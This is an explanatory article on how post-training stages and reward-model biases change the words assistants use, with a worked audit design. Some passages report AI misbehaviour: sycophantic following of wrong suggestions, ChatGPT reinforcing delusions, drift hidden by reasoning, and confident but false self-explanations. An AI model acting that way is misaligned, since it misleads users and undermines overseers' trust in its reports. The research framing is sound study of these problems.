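One way to find such words is to give the same prompts to a base model, which has had only pretraining, and to copies saved after each later stage. Suppose "compliance" appears in the following shares of answers to 1,000 questions:

| Copy of the model | Answers with "compliance" | Change from the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | |
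| After supervised fine-tuning | 9% | +5 points |
| After preference training | 15% | +6 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 16% | +1 point |

Half of the rise would then have occurred during preference training. The comparison wouldn't separate the effect of the new data from that of the new training method, since the developer introduces both together. The same preference data might also have added much less than six points if supervised fine-tuning hadn't already made "compliance" fairly common.

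The base model is the hardest copy to compare fairly because it continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the tenant's question about a deposit, it might write three more questions in the style of a web forum. Researchers can have every copy continue the same passage instead, but this tests less directly how an assistant answers users. Many developers also publish only the base model and the finished one, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the stages in between.

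*The Last Fingerprint* made this kind of two-step comparison for em dashes, using Llama 3.1 8B and ten essay topics. The base model wrote four dashes in 8,186 words and the finished model wrote none in 9,241. If both used dashes at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that later training can suppress a habit as well as strengthen one.

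### Formal, noun-heavy prose

Many institutional words are nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "eligibility" and "compliance". An office might write "Eligibility is subject to confirmation" where a friend would say "They'll check whether you qualify". If later training made a model's prose more noun-heavy, its institutional vocabulary might increase as a result.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models used more nominalisations than people in every register it tested, except for the Qwen models when they wrote stories. All the models also used longer words than people did. The paper compared the models with people, not with base models, so it can't show which stage of training produced this style.

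*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on sets of grammatical features that distinguish one register from another. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, which the paper attributes partly to its lack of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Another possible reason is that davinci-002 predates the use of AI-generated text in training. The effect of tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo depended on the genre.

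Some evidence suggests that base models also have unusual habits. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured 24 features of style in 13 base and tuned models. On average, 19.9 of the features differed from the comparison text by more than 10%, and the tuned models were no closer to it than the base models. Seven of the 13 models used "delve into" more than 11 times as often as the comparison text. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the only source of overused words, though a 10% threshold treats small and large differences alike.

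These studies make it plausible that tuning contributes to a formal style. They don't report counts for words such as "eligibility" or "guidelines", so any effect on institutional vocabulary is extrapolated from their findings on grammar.

### The search for the source of "delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched a database of 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024. They set aside words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". Of the 50 words with the largest unexplained rises, they kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more often than human authors did. One of them, "delves", had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

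The 21 words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and other likely training text than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also weren't especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian raters. Juzek and Ward then measured how well two versions of Llama 2 could predict abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten. The chat version predicted these better than the human originals, while the base version predicted them slightly worse. This suggests that the words came from training done after the base version, but the rewritten abstracts differed from the originals in more than these words.

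To test whether raters might be responsible, Juzek and Ward showed 201 participants in India pairs of abstracts written by ChatGPT. One abstract in each pair contained at least three of the 21 words and the other contained none. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). When the version with the words opened with "delve", participants chose the other one about 58% of the time, perhaps because they recognised "delve" as a sign of AI. The researchers also suspected that they had made some abstracts worse by adding words such as "surpasses" where they didn't fit.

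Juzek and Ward's 2025 study tried to avoid both problems. They first gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the opening halves of 9,853 abstracts and compared the words in the continuations. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and it used 813 of these more often than the human authors had.

| Word | Base model, uses per million | Tuned model, uses per million |
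|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" increased by more than 8,000%, but the base model used it only 0.6 times per million words, which is one or two uses in its 2.3 million words. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the original abstracts were about radar, so some of the other words may also reflect a handful of prompts. "Reliance" and "generalizability" fit the noun-heavy style, but none of the 20 words with the largest increases is clearly legal or intimate.

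For the preference test, the tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers discarded versions with well-known AI words such as "delve", then paired versions with many of the newly identified words with versions of similar length that had few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants and very fast answers, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

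This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the choices as independent even though each participant could make 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and report a highly significant result. However, that test compares the estimated share of 0.524 with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 0.5. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, which puts the estimate only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

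The preference was also inconsistent. Participants chose the word-rich version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, and 54.5% of the time when it didn't.

Comparing the two Llama versions doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either, because the tuned version had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that neither of these steps is known to make models overuse words. But supervised fine-tuning had the stronger effect on word choice in *The Imitation Game*'s mathematics and reasoning models. Juzek and Ward's two studies make it credible that human ratings cause some of the overuse of scientific words, but they don't show how much.

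### What reward models prefer

A reward model learns to predict raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1, so a reward model that learned that preference accurately would score the word-rich abstracts only slightly higher. But a reward model can exaggerate what the raters liked.

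*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five features, including jargon and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to strengthen that feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. In the jargon example, a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". In the vagueness example, the answer says exercise "supports health" without explaining how. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same answers.

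For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs, and they chose the jargon or the vague claims much more often than people did. Across all five features, the stronger version of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (0.36).

The jargon may come partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. People liked jargon less in the experiment, where little else differed between the answers. In the training data, jargon may have appeared in answers that were better for other reasons, such as expertise, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon itself.

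In legal answers, this bias would favour "the lessor is in breach of its obligations" over "your landlord broke the agreement". This is a guess, because Bharadwaj and colleagues used general questions from a chatbot site and didn't test legal language.

Other biases in reward models could train assistants to hedge less. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong answers by an average of 22.6%. If the same bias applied to "I'm not a lawyer", it could help explain a fall in professional disclaimers, but the paper didn't test that phrase.

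They also found that reward models favour or penalise the styles of particular language models. They measured how much more predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model than to a panel of others, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. A developer who trains a model with a reward model that scores another model's style highly could therefore pass on that other model's characteristic phrases to the one being trained.

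Preference training can also change how often words appear by changing the length of answers. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them even when they were correct. A developer that switched from a model that favours long answers to one that penalises them might get shorter answers, which would reduce the prevalence of almost every word. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much assistants learn any of these biases.

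### Scores for single words

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on sensitive words. The researchers had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

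One small Gemma-based reward model gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and some of its lowest to slurs, profanities, "prostitutes" and words for sexual violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. Most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" received the second-lowest. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers of the training data, so reward models learn to give low scores to the words themselves.

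If an assistant learned this bias, it might avoid naming a group even in a harmless answer, such as an explanation of discrimination law. The scores can't show how often this would happen. A word for sexual violence is a terrible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, but it may be necessary in an answer about criminal law. Negative words scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Some low scores have no obvious explanation. For example, "pathologist" was among the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring words.

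Most of the reward models also gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive the words were, this effect was significant in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, but in only five when it asked for the greatest thing and two when it asked for the best. Where it holds, this bias would tend to favour everyday words over rare technical ones, the opposite of the bias towards jargon. It is unknown which of the two would matter more in a legal answer.

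*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the question to study groups of words closer to institutional and affectionate vocabulary. When the question was positive, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority, fairness and individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did. Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, care and loyalty higher. On average, five of the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring tokens were about relationships, such as "Love" and "Compassion", compared with 3.67 for the Llama-based models.

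The difference between achievement and relationships persisted when the reward models had the same preference data and training process. It also appeared in the underlying Llama and Gemma models before instruction tuning. The effect was surprisingly durable across reward models trained for the study with different sources and amounts of preference data.

A developer might therefore change an assistant's vocabulary by building its reward model on a different base model, even if the raters' choices stayed the same. This emergent shift would originate in pretraining but first appear after the preference stage. An investigator who compared copies of the assistant from before and after that stage would date the change correctly but might blame the raters.

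### How a small advantage grows

A slight advantage in each round of training can become a large change in wording. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. The paper compares the process to an experiment begun in 1959, in which a Soviet geneticist bred foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

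For one training step, the equation is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

- s is an answer's score for some trait. For a word, it can be 1 if the answer contains the word and 0 if it doesn't.
- T is the average score over all answers, which for a word is its prevalence. ΔT is the change in T.
- ω is the answer's weight, its probability after the step divided by its probability before. The weights always average 1.
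- Cov(ω, s) is the covariance of weight and score. It is positive if answers with the word tend to gain probability.
- E[ω Δs] is the weighted average change in the scores of the answers themselves. For a word it is zero, because the same text contains the same words before and after training.

Suppose 10% of answers contain "compliance", and one round of training multiplies their probability by 1.2 relative to the others. The average weight is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02. Dividing each weight by this average gives ω = 1.176 for answers with the word and 0.980 for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.176 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.0176, so prevalence rises by about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%.

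If the advantage stays the same, each round multiplies the odds of the word appearing by 1.2. Ten rounds multiply them by 6.19, which brings the prevalence to about 41%, although no rule mentions "compliance". A much smaller advantage can have a similar effect over a longer period:

| Rounds of training | Relative weight 1.2 | Relative weight 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 10.2% |
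| 10 | 41% | 11.9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 45% |

The advantage is unlikely to stay constant in real training. It might disappear once the model has learned whatever raters liked about the answers, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. The starting rate also matters, since a word in 0.1% of answers would reach only 0.6% after ten rounds at a relative weight of 1.2.

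Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on two small Qwen models. One answered arithmetic questions that had four options and came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model learned to follow them, and in the test it followed almost every wrong suggestion. It did not learn to follow them when they were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options.

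The equation's estimate of the total change differed from the measured change by less than 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion. The other test tracked 15 internal features of a model during 20 steps of training on mathematics problems. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Generally, features that were associated with high reward at the start became stronger, and those associated with low reward became weaker.

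These matches are very close, but the equation is true by definition. A good match shows that the researchers estimated the weights accurately, but it can't show why some answers gained weight. Calculating ω also requires the model from after the step, so the equation describes a change that has already happened. Soubki and colleagues say forecasting would need further assumptions. They didn't track any words, so the "compliance" example applies their arithmetic to an invented case.

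### How much of this concerns sensitive words

Most of the evidence about finished models concerns neutral or scientific words, while the evidence about sensitive words comes from reward models scoring one-word answers.

| Vocabulary | Closest measurement | What remains an extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Reward models' preference for technical jargon | That they prefer legal terms |
| Institutional | Models' use of nominalisations, and reward models' rankings of authority words | That tuning adds words such as "guidelines" and "eligibility" |
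| Sexual | Low scores for words of sexual violence and for profanities | That assistants avoid clinical or educational terms as a result |
| Affectionate | High scores for "love" | That assistants use more endearments |
| Therapeutic | Rankings of words about care | That assistants offer more reassurance |

None of these studies followed a legal or intimate word from the raters' choices, through a reward model, to an assistant's answers.

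### Retraining without the suspected cause

The decisive test is to repeat the training with only the suspected cause removed. In the earlier example, "compliance" rose from 9% to 15% during preference training. The developer could return to the copy saved just before that stage and train it again on different versions of the preference data:

| Preference data | Answers with "compliance" |
|---|---|
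| None | 9% |
| All pairs | 15% |
| All except pairs where only the preferred answer contains "compliance" | 11% |
| All except the same number of randomly chosen pairs | 14.5% |

The developer needs the random removal as a control because training on less data could itself reduce the rise. Compared with that control, the suspected pairs account for 3.5 of the six points. Training runs also differ by chance, so the developer should repeat each version several times.

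Even this wouldn't show whether raters liked the word or the answers that contained it. To find out, the developer could keep every pair but replace "compliance" with "following the rules" in the preferred answers. If the word still became more common, training was probably rewarding another quality that tends to accompany it, such as thoroughness. When the suspected cause is a reward model, the equivalent test is to train once with the original reward and once with a corrected one.

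Researchers have completed parts of this test. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models with extra pairs that ranked the preferred answer above a version full of jargon. The models' disagreement with people over jargon fell by 17.1 percentage points. In the same experiments, however, disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, so correcting a reward model can have side effects. Their main experiments evaluated the reward models but did not use them to train an assistant. Murray and colleagues did retrain an assistant, but to study fine-tuning examples. Ibrahim and colleagues used cold-style models as a control for warmth.

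Soubki and colleagues instead suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait. This would probably make "compliance" appear less often, including in answers that need the word. Like a ban in a system prompt, it wouldn't show where the overuse comes from.

Outsiders can't run the decisive test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because they would need the model from before preference training, the preference data or reward model, and the training code. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and Ibrahim and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, but fine-tuning adds a stage of training and can't remove an earlier one. Downloadable models aren't always enough either. Meta released base and tuned versions of Llama, but outsiders can't repeat the training between them without the original preference data.

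Researchers can test whether preference training increases the use of legal words in models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, such as OLMo 3. If removing certain preference pairs stopped the increase, that would show that preference training can cause it. Showing that it did so in a commercial assistant would still require that company's own data and records.

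## A full test from sampling to verdict

In this invented case, a developer releases a new version of its assistant with a new system prompt. The prompt adds one sentence, which instructs the assistant to explain which rule applies whenever it declines a request. Early counts suggest that the share of answers containing an institutional word has risen from 4% to 6%. Both versions of the assistant are available through the developer's API, where customers can write their own system prompt and switch off the safety filter.

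### Fixing the plan in advance

To keep chance rises from influencing the choices, the investigator settles these points before any new answers arrive:

- **Words:** one list of institutional words, already checked on other answers.
- **Prompts:** 1,120 prompts, of which 5% are requests that the assistant should decline.
- **Settings:** the same temperature, reasoning setting and answer format throughout.
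- **Main comparison:** the old version with the old prompt against the new version with the new prompt, both with the filter on.
- **Decision rule:** the rise counts as real if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero. If the interval includes zero but stays within one percentage point of it, the investigator reports no meaningful change. If it includes zero and extends further, the result is undetermined.

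Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Lowering it would make the answers more uniform, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because it also changes the model's behaviour.

Letting a model reason before it answers can hide a change in its behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's behaviour hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it changed steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured harmful and self-interested behaviour, not vocabulary, but a word count might similarly miss a change. If users can switch reasoning off, the investigator should test both settings.

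The investigator runs two checks before the real comparison. The first compares two samples from the old version, which should show a difference close to zero. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. For the second check, the investigator takes 5,600 old answers and inserts a listed word into 112 that had none. The counting program should then report a rise of exactly two percentage points. Kaplan ran similar checks, using fine-tuning to create a change of known strength.

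### How many answers

Even a good test can miss a real change by chance. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which here means that four tests in five would detect a true rise from 4% to 6%. At the 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The old and new prevalences are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If p₁ is 0.04 and p₂ is 0.06, n is about 1,860.

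Several answers to the same prompt are not independent, since a question about returning a coat may call for "policy" every time. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the required sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how similar those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3. Each version therefore needs about 5,600 answers, five for each of the 1,120 prompts.

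The true design effect could be much larger. Miller found that the standard errors for three tests made up of groups of related questions were 1.1 to 3.05 times as large once the calculation allowed for the groups. The required sample grows with the square of that ratio, so these figures correspond to design effects of about 1.2 to 9. A pilot with 100 prompts would give a rough estimate of ρ.

Sending 1,860 different prompts once each would require a third as many answers as the repeated design. Repeats make sense mainly when good prompts are scarce, or when the investigator wants to know how much the answers to a single prompt vary.

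The calculation so far ignores that both versions answer the same prompts. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because this removes much of the variation caused by the questions. If prompts that often produce institutional words in one version also tend to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.8, Miller's formula gives only about 390 prompts with five answers each. The investigator doesn't know the correlation beforehand, so the plan keeps all 1,120.

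### Silent updates

A model can change during the test while its name stays the same. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared their October 2025 results for one API model name with another project's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. The sample was small and a language model did the grading, but a reversal of this size is hard to attribute to chance.

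*You've Changed* (2025) detects modified models by comparing the distributions of features in two sets of texts. It warns that a model can also change while the investigator is still collecting answers. Alternating between the old and new versions reduces this risk, because a short disturbance then affects both. The investigator can also repeat 50 of the prompts every day and look for a sudden change in the answers.

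Stronger checks exist for models with public weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's answers with those of an authentic copy on the investigator's own computer. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detected 10% substitution of another model with a few hundred requests and met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services tested. Outsiders have no authentic copy of ChatGPT or Claude, so they can notice that the answers changed but can't verify which model produced them.

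### The app and the API

Most people use an assistant through its app, while researchers usually test it through the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). They used fresh browser sessions with memory switched off, and sent the app and API copies of each question within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average.

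To test whether hidden system prompts explained the gap between the app and the API, the researchers added publicly circulating copies of the prompts to their API requests. For the five models with available prompts, the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the app and the API may not have been running exactly the same model. Even so, the result shows that pasting a leaked prompt into an API request doesn't reliably reproduce the app.

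Differences between the app and the API can affect therapeutic language too. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. That ratio comes from only 14 conversations in each setting, so its exact size is uncertain. For ChatGPT-5, the overall difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, with less helpful behaviour in the app.

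No single correction would convert API results into app results. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found more sycophancy in the app for three of four models, but DeepSeek's rate on one measure fell from 82.3% through the API to 43.0% in the app. The gap can also change over time. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast gave a pseudo-scientific claim similar scores through both routes in one round of tests (74.8 and 71.7), but in another it gave a steady 75 through the API and mostly zeros on the web. Filters may account for some differences, since *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini and ChatGPT moderate sensitive statements differently on the web and through the API.

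In the invented case, the investigator therefore also sends the prompts through the app before and after the release. If the rate in the app rises from about 4% to 6%, the API is a reasonable stand-in. If it rises to 9%, something in the app that the API lacks has added three points, which the crossed test below can't explain.

### Crossing the version, the prompt and the filter

The release changed the model and the system prompt together. To separate them, the investigator tests each version with each prompt, and repeats all four combinations with the filter off. That makes eight conditions and 44,800 answers. These are the invented results:

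| System prompt | Filter | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | On | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| New | On | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Old | Off | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| New | Off | 3.6% | 5.5% |

A main effect is the average change when one factor changes and the others stay the same. The new version adds 0.2 points under the old prompt and 1.9 under the new one, so its main effect is 1.05 points. The new prompt's main effect is 0.95 points, and the filter's is 0.5.

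With the filter on, the new model alone adds 0.2 points and the new prompt alone adds 0.1, but the two together add 2.0. The remaining 1.7 points are the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present. The sentence added to the prompt has little effect except on the new model. The first two averages therefore don't show that the model and the prompt each contributed about half the rise on their own.

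The filter adds half a point everywhere, perhaps through its notices, so it doesn't explain the rise between the versions. If the developer had also replaced the filter at the release, the investigator would need to compare the old and new filters.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences because chance affects all four figures in the calculation. With the correlation of 0.8 between conditions and a ρ of 0.5, the 95% interval would be about 1.2 to 2.8 points for the overall rise and 0.6 to 2.8 for the interaction. With no correlation, the interval for the interaction would be about −0.2 to 3.6, which includes zero, so the investigator could not tell whether there was an interaction. With real answers, the investigator would calculate the intervals by resampling whole prompts.

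### From results to a verdict

The investigator also writes the following table before seeing the results:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The rise appears in live traffic but disappears when both versions answer the same prompts under the same settings | Artefact |
| The new words appear where a rule, instruction or training target asked for them, and removing it removes them | Designed |
| The new words appear where nobody asked for them, and removing something the developer did for another purpose removes them | Side effect |
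| The source is an accident, such as an unintended pattern in the training examples, and removing it removes the words | Other emergent shift |
| The new version uses the words more under every prompt, and no training records are available | Undetermined |
| The interval for the rise includes zero and extends more than one point from it | Undetermined |

The invented results fit two of these verdicts. The added sentence asks the assistant to explain the relevant rule when it declines a request. If the new version simply obeys, words such as "policy" should become more common in refusals, and the shift is designed. But the new version might also have started citing rules in ordinary answers, for example by telling the tenant with the missing deposit to "follow the applicable procedure". That would be a side effect. Both possibilities can produce the same total:

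| | Old version and prompt | New, if designed | New, if mostly a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to decline (5%) | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| Other requests (95%) | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| All requests | 4% | 6% | 6% |

Counting refusals and ordinary answers separately shows how much of the rise was designed. If the answers match the last column, refusals account for 0.4 of the two additional points and ordinary answers for 1.6. In that case, about a fifth of the rise was designed, and the rest was a side effect of an instruction about refusals.

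This verdict covers the instruction but doesn't explain why the new version of the model responds to it more strongly. The API test can't show whether the developer trained the new version to follow system prompts more closely or whether something else in training caused the change.

### What outsiders can establish

| Question | Evidence available to outsiders | Evidence in the developer's records |
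|---|---|---|
| Did the wording change? | Answers from both versions to the same prompts, while both are available | Saved versions and logged conversations |
| Did the system prompt contribute? | Tests with and without its sentences, if the full text is public | Every prompt in use, including those for tools and memory |
| Did the filter contribute? | Tests with the filter on and off, if the API allows it | Drafts from before filtering |
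| Did the model change under the same name? | A sudden change in answers to repeated prompts | The date and contents of each update |
| Did training ask for the wording? | Published rules and announcements | Rating guides, example answers and reward scores |
| Which training stage caused it? | Copies saved between stages, for a few open models | Saved copies, training data and retraining tests |

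Outsiders can establish quite a lot about what changed and when. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, by Dai, Lurie and colleagues, introduces AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals over time without help from the companies. The same approach would work for tracking a list of words. But Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether a shift comes from a new model, revised instructions, another component or a combination unless they can change individual parts of the system.

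Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI posted Codex's instructions online, including a ban on mentioning goblins, a few days before it explained the ban. Anyone reading the instructions could infer that the model had mentioned goblins too often, but linking the habit to the Nerdy reward required OpenAI's own records.

The developer's records are needed to check both whether anyone asked for the wording and whether that request caused the rise. If a rating guide written before the change told raters to favor answers that cite "policy", the developer intended the wording, but showing that the guide caused the rise would still take a retraining test. An outside auditor with access to the records could check both findings, which matters because a company may prefer to describe an embarrassing habit as an accident.

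### Asking the assistant

Asking the assistant about its word choices is no substitute for this test. In a March 2026 column for Mint, Mala Bhargava complained that ChatGPT overused "quiet" and "calmly" and described its response, which attributed the habit to a "gravitational pull towards certain tone markers" in reflective writing. According to that response, language models optimise for answers that feel non-threatening and thoughtful, and such words recur because they successfully signal that tone across millions of interactions.

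The explanation is plausible, and the second half resembles what researchers suspect about preference training. But ChatGPT cited no counts, training data or reward scores. It could have produced the same answer from articles about AI writing, without any information about its own training. Bhargava's question also presupposed the habit. One check would be to ask ChatGPT why it overuses a word it rarely uses, such as "turnip". If it gave an equally confident account, its explanation of "quiet" would deserve little trust.

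*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt language models' explanations of their own outputs. Models lack access to the processes that generate those outputs, asking for an explanation can change the decision being explained, and a model may give a coherent but false reason because of sycophancy, hallucination or bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, adds that self-reports can vary greatly with the wording of the question.

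Researchers disagree about how far training can fix this. Kaplan rejects asking a model whether it has changed, because the same altered parameters produce its description of itself. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers contrary evidence that models trained to explain their own behaviour could describe it better than the explanations they had learned from, even after their behaviour had drifted and without any training on the drift. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can also learn to describe their internal workings, and whether they can describe them better than other models can.

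Even complete success would not show whether a shift was designed. A model might produce an accurate report that it now writes "quiet" more often, or of which internal features lead to the word, without any record of what its developers wanted or which answers the raters preferred.

An assistant's account can still suggest something to test. If ChatGPT's explanation is right, "quiet" and "calmly" should be more common in reflective answers than in arguments about the same subjects. An investigator could check this by requesting both kinds of answer on 100 subjects and comparing how often the two words appear in each kind.
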